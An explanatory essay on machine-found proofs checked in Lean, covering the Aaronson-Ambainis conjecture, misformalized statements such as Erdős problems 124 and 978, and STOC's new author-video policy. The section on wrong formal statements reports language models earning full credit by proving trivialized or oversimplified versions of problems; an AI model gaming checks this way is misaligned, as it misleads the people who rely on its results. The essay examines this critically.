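A proof from November 2026 shows what a formal check contributes and what people still have to do. In the late 2000s, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s. Most known exponential speedups, such as the one for factoring large numbers, depend on a hidden pattern in the input.

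PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) measures speed by the number of times a computer looks at its input. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many bits. After T looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one if it can estimate this polynomial after reading a few bits.

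PSI gives a small example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all 16 inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, the same as that of x₂. An ordinary computer should read x₄ first. If x₄ is 0, f is between 0.1 and 0.4, and if x₄ is 1, f is between 0.6 and 0.9.

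Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, even among millions of bits, at least one has enough influence to be worth reading. Under their conjecture, if f has degree d and its values have variance v, then some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer could then read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the polynomial hardly varies. They had already proved that the conjecture would rule out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

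Many people tried to prove it, and Aaronson blogged about one attempt in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. A startup called PSI (Physical Superintelligence) ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. It later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

Aaronson did not yet understand the proof when he announced it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he believes it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over the proof and understood it. Four of those experts, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, had proved a special case in August. They wrote an exposition for other researchers and told PSI that the proof brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way."

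The two reasons support different conclusions. The certificate shows that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The experts could judge whether the argument proved the conjecture that people cared about and explain why it worked. Blanc and his colleagues would not have needed to write an exposition if they could have learned everything they wanted to know from the certificate.

Many other proofs were certified before people understood them. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The day after its release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that it had a Lean certificate but that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, thought the paper read like the work of someone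 on psychedelics. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow was also certified before people understood it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that it is correct but call the ordinary-language version "mostly incomprehensible."

These cases are strong evidence that a proof can be checked without anyone understanding its ideas, because the checks succeeded before anyone understood them.

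### When the formal statement is wrong

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what somebody meant. Xena illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The mistake does limited harm, because anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail and may then find out why. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

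In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved, within hours, the formal version in Lean of problem 124 on a list of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On Lean's discussion site, Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal. Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Erdős had published the problem three times and left out a key condition twice. Without that condition the answer follows from a known result, so Lean had correctly checked a proof of an easier problem than the one Erdős had in mind.

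*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems in Lean, distinguishes errors introduced in translation from errors already in the original text. One of its examples is Erdős problem 978, about a polynomial f of degree k. The question is whether f(n) is free of (k − 2)th powers for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. When k is 3, this requires that no prime divides f(n), so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1, which can happen only finitely often. A mathematician would assume that the question excludes such cases, but in Lean somebody has to exclude them explicitly, and the attempts to do so led to a corrected version of the original problem.

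Problems that require an answer instead of a proof can be mistranslated in another way. Suppose a student has to find every number x for which x² = 2x, which are 0 and 2. A careless translation requires only a proof that there is a set S such that x is in S exactly when x² = 2x. A program can choose S to be "the set of all x for which x² = 2x," and then it only has to prove that x² = 2x exactly when x² = 2x. The kernel accepts this proof, although nobody has found 0 or 2. *Sage* (2026) analyses this trick and calls it syntactic trivialization. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), language models have also received full credit for proving oversimplified versions of problems in a standard test.

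Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could still be misled.

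A statement is easier to check when the library already defines its terms. OpenAI also proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement takes only nine lines because Mathlib already defines the function. The statement of Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of all the unusual groups. He thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

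That is reasonable evidence, but it relies on what mathematicians already believe about these groups. For a new conjecture, nobody knows in advance whether the statement should be provable, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. The kernel cannot do this because it processes only the formal statement. A language model might help, but the comparison would depend on what the two texts mean, not on checking moves in a formal system.

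### Where the proofs came from

The checks do not show that anyone found these proofs by searching through meaningless strings. The British Museum algorithm had only the axioms and the rules, whereas systems like OpenAI's and PSI's use language models, which learn mostly from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. PSI credits earlier mathematicians, among them David Reimer, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, with ideas that the proof uses.

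OpenAI's manuscripts also suggest that the model did not depend on formal derivations. More than half were ordinary mathematical papers, with arguments in words and formulas and no Lean code. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal versions later. A finished paper doesn't show how the model arrived at the argument, and the model may have used Lean along the way. But it could evidently state and organize hundreds of results in the language mathematicians use with one another.

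The whole process was still formal in Fodor's sense, like any program on a digital computer. But the models also drew on what people had written about the formulas, so these proofs don't support the more interesting version of the reasoning claim, that the formulas and the rules for transforming them are enough.

Formal checking can still help with discovery. Taylor works on papers of more than 100 pages that divide into five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Once Lean has checked a part, he and his colleagues can take bigger risks with the others. Avigad and colleagues expect AI systems to write formal proofs as they work and use Lean to remove the faulty steps. In both cases, something other than Lean has to suggest what to try. Taylor adds that people who formalize a theorem carefully by hand gain "perhaps the deepest understanding" of it, because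 they have to find the best way to state it and decide what others might reuse.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because authors may not understand their own papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or its area, and that authors who do this probably could not explain their results or answer questions about them. The committee was also worried about the number of submissions, which was about 800 in both 2025 and 2026 and is 1,665 on the public list for 2027.

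For STOC 2027, nobody may author more than five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use language models. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. The *Author Video Instructions* require a human presenter and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The committee calls these policies experiments.

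The opposite view is common among people who verify software. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) argues that, at least in theory, once the statement is right, the contents of the proof are irrelevant and "only its existence matters." He acknowledges that people may have to repair a proof when the program changes, and that a complicated proof can overwhelm the checker. Epoch AI applies a similar standard to mathematics in a benchmark of open problems, where a model succeeds if it produces a Lean proof of a conjecture or of its negation.

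Langley's argument is convincing for programs. Someone who relies on a program wants to know that it never corrupts a file, and rarely hopes to learn anything from the proof. The argument is also partly right about mathematics. Once the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had a certificate, its consequence for quantum computers followed from the older theorem, whether or not anyone understood the new proof.

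But a certificate is much less useful to someone who wants to adapt the argument to another problem. Avigad and colleagues observe that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness. They think Anthropic's 13 million lines probably have little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing with his own formalization of a more modern proof. Avigad and colleagues also describe a sphere-packing project whose members received AI-generated code and found it easier to throw it away and start again. In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of Axiom Math say that Lean files are for the checker and papers are for conveying ideas to people.

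STOC's committee therefore has good reason to ask for more than a correct proof, as Thurston did in 1994. A video is only a rough test of understanding, since an author can rehearse the main ideas of a long proof without following all of it. Questions from an expert would be harder to prepare for, but no committee could arrange them for 1,665 papers.
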